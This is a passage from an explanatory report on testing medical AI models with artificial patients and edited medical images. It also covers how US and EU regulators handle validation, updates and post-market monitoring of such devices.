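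Physiological constraints can remove some of these cases. Pias and colleagues kept each reading within the range in their data, made the readings continuous over time, and changed related vital signs together in some tests. But two readings that are each possible may still be impossible together. Stricter rules on combinations would help, but they risk excluding rare, real patients. The limits on wind power during icing carry a similar risk.

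Even when an artificial patient is medically possible, the label can be wrong, because many people with a high fever survive intensive care. If such a patient's true risk of death is 15%, a model that predicts 15% is right, but it would count as a failure here because its prediction is below the LSTM's alert threshold of 22%. The 66% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many real deaths the models would miss. Tests of whether predicted risk moves in the right direction are more convincing, because making all six vital signs dangerous shouldn't lower a patient's risk, even if the exact risk is unknown.

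Clinicians can check both an artificial patient and its label, but they have time for only a few cases. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 artificial patients. Even if those 18 had been chosen at random and had no faults, up to about 15% of the rest could have been faulty, at 95% confidence.

Gurram and colleagues' review shows why such checks are needed. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist still saw the lesion in 16 of 36 images from which software had supposedly erased it. They also saw a lesion in 5 of 36 untouched lesion-free images, so some of the 16 may not have been failed erasures. The commercial models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, compared with 65% on the other 16. Imperfect editing therefore explains only part of the result.

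The specialists had trouble telling edited images from unedited ones, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68. An image can evidently look authentic and still have the wrong label. A program trained to detect the control edits did better, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the editing leaves traces that a model could learn to use.

The strongest reply to the objection is to test whether the artificial cases predict what happens under real shifts. The counterfactual X-rays did well on this test, although no radiologist reviewed them. Testers could check the mortality models in a similar way, by finding real patients with the same abnormal readings and comparing their death rate with the predicted risks. As with driving simulators, though, they can make this comparison only for conditions that someone has already recorded.

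### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical AI devices before companies can sell them. Its 67 pages of draft recommendations cover a device's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA encourages developers in this draft to validate performance across representative populations and then monitor devices for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The FDA has placed the final version on its B-list of priorities, behind more urgent topics.

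A retrained model may behave differently from the one the FDA authorised, so updates need separate treatment. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company submit a plan that describes each planned change and how the company will assess it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The law firm Knobbe notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

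The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative models. In August, it published a discussion paper in which it asks about evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper classifies devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

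In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires clinical evidence before a device is sold and surveillance afterwards. An independent body must assess most diagnostic software. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for risk management, representative data, robustness to errors and faults, and monitoring. Under the Act as adopted, these apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed a later date.

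Neither EU law requires a particular test for rare shifts, and the US guidance doesn't appear to either. Developers have to consider foreseeable risks, which could include a pandemic or a new scanner, but they largely choose the tests themselves. Representative data can't replace such tests, because even a representative sample may include nobody with a rare condition.

Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the FDA has authorised over 1,600 AI devices but lacks a central way to track how they perform in use. The agency has hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop one, but such a system can detect a rare shift only after it has begun to affect patients. A company could also include a fixed set of artificial patients in its change-control plan and run every new version of the model on them before release.
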